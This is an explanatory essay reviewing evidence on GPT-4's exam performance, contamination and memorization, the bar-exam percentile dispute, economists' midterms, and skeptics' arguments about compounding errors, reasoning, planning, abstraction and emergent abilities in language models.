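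Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He worried that some people were now overreacting, and thought many of them should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their work was going.

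## Did GPT-4's exam scores show general ability?

GPT-4's exam scores showed that it knew a great deal and could often apply that knowledge to questions it had never seen. They were weaker evidence of general ability. In spring 2023 GPT-4 got the top mark in the class on one economics exam and 4 points out of 90 on another.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI gave GPT-4 more than 30 exams written for people. The best-known result came from the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states require law graduates to pass before they can practice. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and OpenAI put that near the 90th percentile of test-takers.

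| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE Verbal, for admission to graduate school | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
| GRE Writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Calculus BC, for high-school students | 1 of 5 (0th–7th) | 4 of 5 (43rd–59th) |
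| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest | 36 of 150 (10th–19th) | 30 of 150 (6th–12th) |
| Codeforces programming contests | Rating of 260 (below 5th) | Rating of 392 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 also scored 86.4% on MMLU, far above the 75.2% scored by the best model from any other developer. But the gains were uneven. GPT-4 scored no better than GPT-3.5 on the GRE writing section and still did very badly in programming contests.

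OpenAI reported that it had not trained GPT-4 specifically for these exams. On multiple-choice questions, the model did equally well on average before and after fine-tuning with human feedback. Its exam ability therefore came mainly from pretraining, the stage that scaling laws describe.

Bommarito and Katz predicted in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) that a language model would soon pass the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. They had found that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of those questions correctly, twice the rate expected from guessing. They later helped to test GPT-4, which got about 76%.

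### Had GPT-4 already seen the questions?

Skeptics first objected that GPT-4 might have trained on the exam questions. This is called contamination, and it inflates a score because a model can sometimes reproduce an answer it has read without being able to solve a similar problem.

OpenAI checked for contamination by searching GPT-4's training data for the exam questions. It removed all spaces and symbols from both, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and counted the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the training data. It then scored each exam with and without the contaminated questions and reported the lower score. It found matches for 39% of the LSAT questions and none of the bar exam questions.

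This method catches exact copies but misses paraphrases. If someone had reposted a question with one word changed in every 40 characters, no string of 50 characters would match. Developers can instead convert each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measure how close the lists are, but they then have to choose how close counts as a match. Outsiders could not run either check because OpenAI kept the training data secret. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) notes that nobody can independently verify OpenAI's finding for the bar exam.

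GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so outsiders could still compare its results on older and newer questions. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported a test by the engineer Horace He on easy problems from Codeforces. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the date had made no difference, the chance of all ten successes being on the older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000.

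Narayanan and Kapoor then tested GPT-4 on easy problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved those published before 5 September and none of those published after 12 September. A gradual rise in difficulty would not produce such a sudden break. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it also produced a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

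OpenAI used recent contests to calculate GPT-4's published Codeforces rating, so memorization did not inflate it, which is partly why it was so low. The experiment shows how much memorization could have affected the other exam scores. Narayanan and Kapoor could not repeat it on those exams because they could not reliably sort the questions by date.

Some exams, however, were too new for GPT-4 to have memorized. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that GPT-4 took the bar exam from July 2022, ten months after its training data ended. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in a footnote that GPT-4 had probably not seen the bar exam before. The evidence against memorization is strongest for the essays, because the multiple-choice questions came from official practice material that anyone could buy. Microsoft and OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on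 medical licensing questions that were behind a paywall, so it was less likely to have memorized them.

GPT-4 did not do well on every fresh exam. It scored 30 points on the November 2022 AMC 10 mathematics exam in OpenAI's table, which is the average score for random guessing. The exam has 25 questions with five choices each and gives six points for a correct answer. Memorization cannot explain GPT-4's success on the bar exam essays, but that success did not carry over to unfamiliar mathematics.

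### What did the bar exam measure?

Narayanan and Kapoor thought a second, deeper problem was that a high exam score may not imply the same abilities in a language model as in a person, even if the model had never seen the questions. Exams are useful because people who do well on them usually have other abilities too. Someone who can apply contract law to an invented dispute, without notes, can probably help a client with a real one. A language model may reach the same answer through much shallower reasoning, because it has read thousands of similar questions. The linguist Emily Bender similarly said that tests designed for people lack construct validity for machines, meaning they may not measure the same ability.

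The bar exam also heavily tests knowledge of the law, which is what language models are best at. Martínez (2024) points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that people take the exam closed-book, while GPT-4 effectively took it open-book. Illinois Tech, where Daniel Katz taught, went much further than the evidence when it announced in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) that the result proved AI could perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

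Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, also questioned the percentile itself. OpenAI had not explained how it calculated the figure, and the organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. A score of 298 does come close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February bar exam in Illinois. But most people who take the exam in February have failed it before. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 people who took it in Illinois were repeating it. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups:

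| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

He estimated the last two rows by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. About 62% of first-time test-takers scored below GPT-4, and about 31% scored below 270, the most common passing mark. That leaves 31% who passed with a lower score than GPT-4, out of the 69% who passed at all, and 31 divided by 69 is 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%.)

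Martínez then checked the score by running the multiple-choice section 50 times. GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original result. The prompt made a large difference. GPT-4 got 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer each question and 79.5% when he added sample questions with explanations. Among first-time test-takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

Martínez had less confidence in GPT-4's essay score on the bar exam, which made up almost half of its total. The graders were lawyers, but they did not report any training in marking bar exams or use the official marking guidelines. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by Maryland, and nobody knew what marks those answers had received. The graders also knew at first which essays GPT-4 had written. OpenAI's other results also give some reason for doubt, because GPT-4 did not improve on GPT-3.5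 in any of the three other writing exams Martínez looked at.

The researchers who ran the original test rejected his lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* But even on his figures, GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time test-takers and GPT-4 at the 62nd. He called the improvement "undoubtedly impressive" in NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, and was more concerned about the essays, because they are closer to what lawyers do every day. His correction weakens GPT-4's comparison with lawyers much more than its comparison with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also trained on an enormous amount of text, so access to memorized text cannot by itself explain why GPT-4 did so much better, although better recall could explain part of it.

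### Bryan Caplan's midterms

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, began as a skeptic. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his fall 2022 midterm in labor economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Friends had told him that AI was already better at economics than most of their students, and he concluded that enthusiasts were picking out its best answers.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, offered Caplan a bet. Barnett wins if an AI of his choice gets an A or A− on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. The AI may take each exam only once, and Caplan marks it as he would a student. Barnett paid the $500 stake in advance. Caplan had won all 24 of his completed bets. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise, and that he saw little reason to think AI was an exception.

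Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave it the same exam and marked its answers himself, scoring them 66 out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A. A reader then ran the exam again for Caplan, who scored the answers at 73, the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He now put his chance of winning the bet at 10–15%, but he did not concede. There is no sign that he has done so since, and the deadline is more than two years away.

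Caplan first thought that his blog post, which included the model answers, had entered the training data, but friends told him it had not. To be sure, he gave GPT-4 the midterm for a new course that had no earlier exams. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. "This is the real deal," Caplan wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

The new exam rules out copied answers, but GPT-4 could still have read the ideas behind the questions. One question was about a published essay by Caplan, and another was about his explanation of why liberal Californians move to Texas. Readers of his blog, Bet On It, complained that students mainly had to paraphrase his opinions. The complaint is partly fair, because on the earlier midterm GPT-4 got full marks on both questions about what a particular economist had written. But without those two questions it would have scored 53 out of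 80, or 66%, which is still an A.

GPT-4 could also reason through some questions. One question on the new exam was about a pandemic policy that saves 800,000 years of life but lowers everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. GPT-4 correctly calculated that the policy does more harm than good once the population is above 80 million. It did worse on a question about a licensing requirement for car mechanics that doesn't improve their work. Caplan's answer was that wages must rise, because licensing reduces the supply of mechanics but not the demand for them. GPT-4 answered that customers might refuse to pay more, and got 3 points out of 10.

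### Steven Landsburg's questions

In April 2023 Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, gave ChatGPT nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course. It scored zero, which surprised him a little, he wrote in The Big Questions' *ChatGPT fails economics*. A reader with access to GPT-4 then gave it the same questions, and the next day Landsburg published its answers, which scored 4 out of 90, in The Big Questions' *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023).

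In one question, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. A shopper likes both fruits equally and wants to do what is best for society. GPT-4 recommended the pear because monopolies are inefficient, but the shopper should buy the apple. Competition pushes the price of a pear down to what an extra pear costs to produce, while a monopolist charges more than an extra apple costs. If both fruits sell for $1, the pear uses up $1 of resources and the apple might use only 60 cents. GPT-4 had the relevant facts about monopolies and competition right, but it gave the conclusion that usually goes with them, which was wrong in this case.

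In another question, 100 identical people wait in line every day for cheap raspberries, and the government gives them free coffee. Each cup costs $1, and they value it at 75 cents. GPT-4 put the cost to society at 100 × ($1 − $0.75) = $25. Landsburg's answer was $100, because free coffee makes waiting more attractive, so people join the line or arrive earlier until the extra trouble cancels the benefit. A reader, Sebastian Kranz, built an example in which the line would not grow. Landsburg replied that people would then compete for the front places by getting up earlier. A full-credit answer thus depended on an assumption about the line that Landsburg had not stated.

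He was also a strict marker. On one question GPT-4 correctly calculated a monopolist's profit, and he gave no credit for the calculation because students should have known how to do it before taking the course. The post gives no student marks for comparison, so it doesn't show how far behind a typical student GPT-4 was. But several of GPT-4's errors were serious under any marking scheme. For example, it wrote that a monopolist maximizes profit by setting price equal to marginal cost, which is what competitive firms do.

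| Economics test | What it mainly required | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Understanding in College Economics | Introductory knowledge | ChatGPT | 91st percentile in microeconomics, 99th in macroeconomics |
| Caplan's labor economics midterm | Explaining and applying ideas from the course | GPT-4 | 73 of 100 |
| Caplan's new midterm | The same, for a new course | GPT-4 | 74 of 90 |
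| Landsburg's exam questions | Following a principle to an unexpected conclusion | GPT-4 | 4 of 90 |

The first row comes from Geerling, Mateer and colleagues, in *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*. ChatGPT did better than most students on that test but got nothing right on Landsburg's exam, although both covered economics. Even on Caplan's midterm, GPT-4 lost most of its marks where it had to follow an argument through, as in the question about mechanics. The two professors' results are therefore compatible, since Caplan's exams showed that GPT-4 could explain and apply a course's main ideas well enough to compete with good students, while Landsburg's showed that it was unreliable when a problem resembled a familiar one but had a different answer.

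Landsburg's result is also a poor guide to what GPT-4 could do when prompted differently. One reader asked it to answer a question as Landsburg would, and it gave a good, correct answer. Landsburg called this "mildly impressive", but said a policymaker needs to know which answer is right, not what various people would say. He also told Barnett that he was close to agnostic about what AI would be able to do in 2028.

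Another model showed the same weakness. Eleven months later, Alex Tabarrok, the economist whom Caplan and Barnett had chosen to settle disputes over their bet, tried some of the same questions on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. According to Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (2024), Claude also chose the wrong fruit, though it reached the right answer after several rounds of questioning.

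### New exams in 2025 and 2026

Law professors at the University of Maryland have repeatedly given their final exams to AI models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, got grades from B+ down to D. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took eight exams in spring 2025 and got three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. These results make it much harder to dismiss high scores as memorization.

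In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model would have little to draw on if asked about a new judicial decision. This problem affected o3 on an administrative law exam, where it received one of its lowest grades. Its training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a central case in the field, so the ruling was missing from what it had learned. A lawyer would have looked it up, and a model with access to a search engine could do the same.

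A year later, GPT-5.5 got two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. In *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026) saw no noticeable improvement over o3 and suggested that progress on legal tests might be leveling off. They acknowledged that eight exams are too few to show this. A model that already gets As also has little room to improve on a student grading curve.

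Progress in mathematics is clearer. In 2023, GPT-4 scored no better than chance on the AMC 10. In 2025, an OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems are new every year. That result, however, depended on reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

Test-makers also needed harder questions. By January 2026, models scored above 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published that paper with a large group of contributors. Their replacement for MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of new questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The organizers accepted a question only if the leading models had failed it, as a contributor explains in Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam*. This guaranteed low scores at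 the start, so the later increase is more informative. In February 2025 the best models scored about 9%, and a new OpenAI research agent nearly tripled that, Fortune (2025) reported. By July, xAI's Grok 4 had reached 44.4%.

Harder questions do not answer the objection that exams may measure something different in a machine than in a person. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and the University of Sydney (2026) warned that a model could excel at the exam and still struggle with an ordinary work task. It pointed to GDPval, a test in which models produce realistic work, such as project documents and data analyses. But *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (Reiter, 2025) cites a review of AI in law by Kapoor and others, which found that the abilities that would make the most difference to legal work are the hardest to measure.

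## Which abilities did skeptics say scaling could not supply?

Skeptics said in 2023 that larger language models would still lose accuracy over long answers, invent facts, reason badly about unfamiliar problems, plan poorly and lack an understanding of the physical world. Later models became far better at reasoning, planning and long answers. Much of that improvement came from reasoning models, which get extra training in working through a problem before answering, and from tools such as programs that run code. The prediction that models would keep inventing facts has proved more accurate, and whether they understand the physical world is unresolved.

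### LeCun on compounding errors

Yann LeCun argued that language models have a flaw that training can reduce but never remove. They are autoregressive, meaning that each token they write becomes part of the text from which they predict the next. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

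P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per token, e | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.6% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

LeCun presented the argument in March 2023 at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory experience to understand language. In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that human feedback might lower the chance of error at each token, but said the probability of a correct answer would still fall exponentially with length. He thought a solution would require equally fluent models that were not autoregressive.

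The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out, but it rests on three assumptions:

- The error rate is the same at every point in the answer.
- Errors are independent, so one error makes another neither more nor less likely.
- Errors are permanent, so an answer that goes wrong never recovers.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself said in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors was a strong assumption. Critics mostly attacked the assumption that errors are permanent. In the discussion below the essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one critic noted that a model writing out its reasoning can state a wrong answer and then correct it.

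Even a modest ability to recover changes the result completely. Let c be the probability that an answer on a wrong path returns to a correct one at the next step, and let s_n be the probability that it is on a correct path after n steps. Then:

s_n = (1 − e) × s_(n−1) + c × (1 − s_(n−1))

Over a long answer, this probability settles at c/(c + e) instead of falling to zero. With an error rate (e) of 1% and a recovery rate (c) of 10%, it settles at 91%. With a recovery rate of 0.1%, it settles at only 9%. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) included a recovery term like this in a proof about multi-step reasoning and still concluded that models would usually fail on long problems. They expected c to be much smaller than e because they considered a model that reaches the right result from a wrong input by luck. A model that checks its work should recover far more often.

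One participant in the same discussion defended LeCun without relying on the formula. The participant argued that small differences between a model's text and human text add up, so a long answer eventually reaches situations where the training data has no examples of how to continue well. The participant expected the problem to be worst in fields where people do their thinking in private, because published work rarely shows mistakes and their corrections. To test this, the participant had GPT-4 play chess against the program Stockfish. GPT-4 made 24 legal moves, far more than GPT-3.5 had managed, and then proposed three illegal ones, including one with a rook that Stockfish had just captured.

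Later results fit the formula only if the error rate is now tiny. AI agents complete long software tasks, and models have solved open mathematical problems. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 20,000-token answer would have about two chances in a billion of being correct. These successes could mean either that models now make very few errors or that they recover from many. To find out which, Miranda proposes measuring how the success rate falls as answers get longer and checking which of the two formulas fits.

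LeCun was still making this claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

### A model of the physical world

LeCun also argued that language alone cannot give a system a model of how the physical world works. People seldom write down what everyone learns by seeing and touching things, so even enormous amounts of text may leave it out. At the 2025 seminar he recommended a different design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next and can ignore unpredictable details. Such a predictive model would be useful for planning, according to a discussion with LeCun published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. A program that can predict what each action would cause can search for the actions that lead to a desired result, such as a chemical compound with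 a particular property or a successful treatment for a patient.

GPT-4 proposed a sensible way to stack nine eggs, a book and a laptop. This counts against the strongest version of his claim, since the model had evidently learned something about fragile objects from text. But describing a stack is easier than building one, which requires continual adjustment as things slip. The later successes in mathematics and programming are little evidence for or against the claim because neither activity involves handling objects. Many newer models also train on images, so their successes are not evidence of what they would have learned from language alone.

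### Marcus on unreliability

Before GPT-4's release, Gary Marcus predicted that it would still invent facts and make foolish errors that were hard to foresee. OpenAI's technical report confirmed that GPT-4 did both.

GPT-4 did better than its predecessors on everyday questions like those Marcus and Ernest Davis had put to GPT-3, as the stack of eggs showed, but its answers were erratic. When a user gave it a woman's heart rate at 9 a.m., her blood pressure at 7 p.m., and her time of death, 11 p.m., GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to be sure whether she had been alive at noon. It also counted 28 negation signs in a row of 27, an error similar to that of one of the GPT-3 models Marcus and Davis tested, which had miscounted frogs on a log.

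Marcus's prediction was correct, but it was hard to get wrong because he gave no error rate. A model that makes a foolish mistake in one of every ten answers fits it, and so does one that makes a foolish mistake in one of every ten thousand, although the second would be useful for far more purposes. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, still supports his general complaint. It finds that reasoning improved after GPT-4 but remained far from guaranteed, and that scores could vary significantly with question wording, available tools and evaluation method.

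### Arkoudas's 21 problems

Konstantine Arkoudas, a computer scientist at the company Dyania Health, tested GPT-4 on 21 problems, including the question about the woman who died at 11 p.m. It failed all of them, and in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) he called it "utterly incapable of reasoning." He had invented most of the problems and altered the rest so that GPT-4 could not recall the answers. He also questioned GPT-4 about its explanations, because a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning.

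In another problem, Arkoudas asked for an example in which P implies Q, and some object has property P but lacks property Q. No such example can exist. GPT-4 offered −2, with P meaning "even" and Q meaning "positive". It noted that an even number need not be positive, which ruled out its own example, but then concluded that the example met all the conditions. After more questions, it suggested that there might be no example. When Arkoudas asked for a proof either way, it again answered that an example existed.

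Some of his readers got different results. Hacker News user owenversteeg tried five of the problems and reported that GPT-4 solved them all, then found a sixth that it failed. Others in the thread had less success.

| Problem | Arkoudas | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Was the woman alive at noon? | Wrong | One correct. Another got no clear answer, then "it can be reasonably assumed" after telling GPT-4 it was good at reasoning |
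| Facing Texas from South Dakota, is Boston to the left or right? | Wrong | One correct, one wrong |
| Count 27 negation signs | Wrong | Correct in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Choose two random numbers and multiply them | Wrong | Wrong, with different numbers |
| Which cards must you turn over to test a rule? | Wrong | Wrong |

The paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, and OpenAI kept changing the one in ChatGPT. Results also vary by chance because a model picks its words partly at random. If it solves a problem 30% of the time, one person can easily see it fail while another sees it succeed, and both reports will be accurate.

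Arkoudas expected critics to accuse him of cherry-picking failures. He answered that a buyer who finds a flat tire on a car doesn't care that the other three are fine. This is a good argument against engineers or doctors relying on GPT-4, because a few basic errors are enough to make it unreliable for them. But it doesn't justify his claim that GPT-4 is "utterly incapable" of reasoning, which even one properly reasoned solution would refute.

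Arkoudas also claimed that GPT-4 reasoned worse than an average person, but he did not give people the same problems. One of them, the card problem, is notoriously hard. In his version, each card has a number on one side and a color on the other, and the visible sides are 50, 16, red, yellow, 23, green and 30. The rule is that a multiple of 4 always has yellow on the back. To test it, you need to turn over 16, red and green, because a red or green card might have a multiple of 4 on its other side. According to owenversteeg, fewer than 10% of students in the original study of this kind of problem got it right. Arkoudas had anticipated this objection, arguing that people usually correct such mistakes when questioned, while GPT-4 kept making them.

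He limited his conclusion to GPT-4. He thought it implausible that a system built on a language model would ever reason like a well-trained engineer, but said only testing could settle the matter. *LLMs can't reason?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, agreed with his findings, on the basis of more limited experiments, and called for research instead of "naive confidence" that someone would soon solve the problem.

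### Altered versions of familiar tasks

One conversation cannot show whether GPT-4 solved a problem by reasoning or by following a familiar pattern. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) separated the two by changing one rule in each of 11 tasks. For example, they changed addition from base 10 to base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 45 and 38 in base 9, you add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, so you write 4 and carry 1. Then you add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 84. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, so a system that understands addition should manage both.

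The table shows six of the tasks. In all of them the researchers told the models to think step by step.

| Task and change | GPT-4, familiar version | GPT-4, altered version | GPT-3.5, altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 9.8% |
| Working out what a program does when lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 10.6% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal with knights and bishops swapped (guessing gives 50%) | 87.8% | 53.6% | 48.9% |
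| Locating objects on a map turned upside down | 98.0% | 9.0% | 29.0% |
| Drawing conclusions from premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 42.0% |
| Completing a set in a card game with one rule reversed | 100.0% | 61.0% | 7.0% |

Wu and colleagues also tested the models' comprehension of the new rules. GPT-4 correctly named the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of its failures at addition. On maps, GPT-4 seemed to have learned the convention of putting north at the top better than the spatial relations themselves. This result is relevant to LeCun's claim about the physical world.

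But GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on five of the six altered tasks, often by a wide margin, so OpenAI had improved more than recall. GPT-4 also learned quickly from examples. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked sums in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. They concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in these models.

The comparison is imperfect because sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, which makes them a little harder, and because Wu and colleagues did not test people. They suspected that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had to hurry, but would succeed with enough time. A reasoning model differs from GPT-4 in a similar way, because it can spend much longer on a problem.

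### Long multiplication

Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. A system that gets each of 20 steps right 97.4% of the time would do equally well, so a poor overall score can come from individually reliable steps. Because GPT-4's training data was secret, they then trained a model themselves.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out every step did not solve this, and neither did training it for much longer, which cost about $50,000 for one version and $40,000 for another.

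The model had learned shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a number ending in 7 times a number ending in 9 always ends in 3. A model can learn this without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues looked at problems that multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size the model had not been trained on, and found at least one mistake in the written steps for 82.3% of the correct answers. The model had not reached those answers by following the steps it wrote down.

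Dziri and colleagues ran their training experiments on GPT-3 because they had limited access to GPT-4 and a limited budget. The results are therefore good evidence about how GPT-3 learned arithmetic, but weaker evidence about what a larger model could learn. The researchers recommended adding planning modules and methods that let a model improve its first attempt.

### Planning with blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested planning with Blocksworld, a puzzle that AI researchers have used for decades. The solver must rearrange stacks of colored blocks by moving one at a time, and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. *PlanBench* (2022), the group's set of tests, gives the rules in plain English, and a program can check whether each plan obeys them and reaches the goal.

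A single correct plan is little evidence that a language model can plan. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-3 a solved problem, in which the blue block was taken off the orange one and put down, and the orange block was then placed on the blue one. In the new problem, the yellow block was on the orange one, and the goal was to get the orange block onto the red one. GPT-3 wrote a correct plan, but it only had to copy the first solution and change two colors. The test therefore used 500 problems for each task. A later paper, also called *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), put the rules in a formal planning language to test whether a model depends on everyday wording.

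Longer plans are harder because every move changes which moves are possible next. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses problems with 3 to 12 blocks and plans of up to 39 moves. It reports that standard language models still consistently fail beyond a few blocks, even when they reason step by step, and proposes training models to recover from bad moves.

Long software projects show that current AI systems can still plan when they can learn from their mistakes along the way. An agent writing software can run its program, see an error message and revise its approach, while the Blocksworld tests usually require a complete plan with no feedback.

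### Abstraction puzzles

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied whether GPT-4 could grasp a simple concept and recognize it in new forms. Their test is based on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

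*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) groups puzzles around 16 basic concepts, such as "above and below" and "same and different", with 30 puzzles for each. Someone who solves nearly all 30 probably understands the concept, rather than having found a trick that works on only one puzzle. People did much better than GPT-4. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes a program that scored 20.5% on the benchmark as comparable to GPT-4.

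Critics objected that comparing people with GPT-4 on these puzzles was unfair because people saw pictures while GPT-4 received rows of text. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell et al., 2023) responded by giving GPT-4 more detailed instructions with a solved example, and by testing a version that accepted images. The large gap between people and GPT-4 remained, and the image version did substantially worse than the text version, so the format of the puzzles could not explain GPT-4's failures.

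*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested three reasoning models on the same puzzles: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All three scored far above GPT-4o and two other models without reasoning training. The study also compared the rules that people and models gave for their answers, since a model can produce the right grid for the wrong reason.

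### Did abilities really appear suddenly?

Skeptics had pointed to abilities that models lacked, and enthusiasts replied that new abilities sometimes appeared unexpectedly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They asked whether further scaling would produce more of these abilities.

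Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the jumps could come from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If each token has probability p of being right, the score is p^10.

| Accuracy per token, p | Share of answers fully correct, p^10 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

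Accuracy per token rises at a nearly constant rate, but the score stays near zero for a while and then jumps. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that the jump looks even more abrupt if researchers test only a few model sizes.

This argument weakens the case of enthusiasts who treat every jump as a sign that scale produces abilities from nowhere, and of skeptics who treat a score near zero as proof that an ability is missing. A model that scores 2.8% may already be getting 70% of the tokens right. LeCun used the same formula, with 1 − e in place of p. He kept the error rate fixed and made the answer longer, which drives the success rate toward zero. If the length is fixed and the error rate falls, the formula predicts rapid improvement. Cutting errors from 10% to 1% per token raises the success rate on a 100-token answer from about 0.003% to 37%.

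*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) defended emergence, objecting that some of the smoother measures can improve even when a model has learned nothing useful. One such measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On a multiple-choice test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second model scores better, even though neither model uses the question and both would be right a quarter of the time.

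The same paper found that some abilities appear only when pretraining loss falls below a certain level. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes its conclusion that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability that looks sudden on one measure and gradual on another should count as emergent. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness as contested. The answer may depend on the purpose. A researcher forecasting progress needs the gradual measure, but the jump is real for someone adding up an invoice, who needs every digit to be right.

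### Reasoning models and tools

Arkoudas doubted that tools could make up for a model's poor reasoning. To use a calculator or a theorem prover, he argued, a model must break a problem into parts, choose the right tool for each and combine the results, all of which requires reasoning. He was right that tools do not remove the need to reason, but they can reduce it. Writing a short program to multiply two numbers takes less careful work than multiplying them step by step. A tool can also report an error, which lets the model try again. Miranda therefore thinks the important comparison is between language models with and without a reliable checker, rather than between autoregressive models and some other design.

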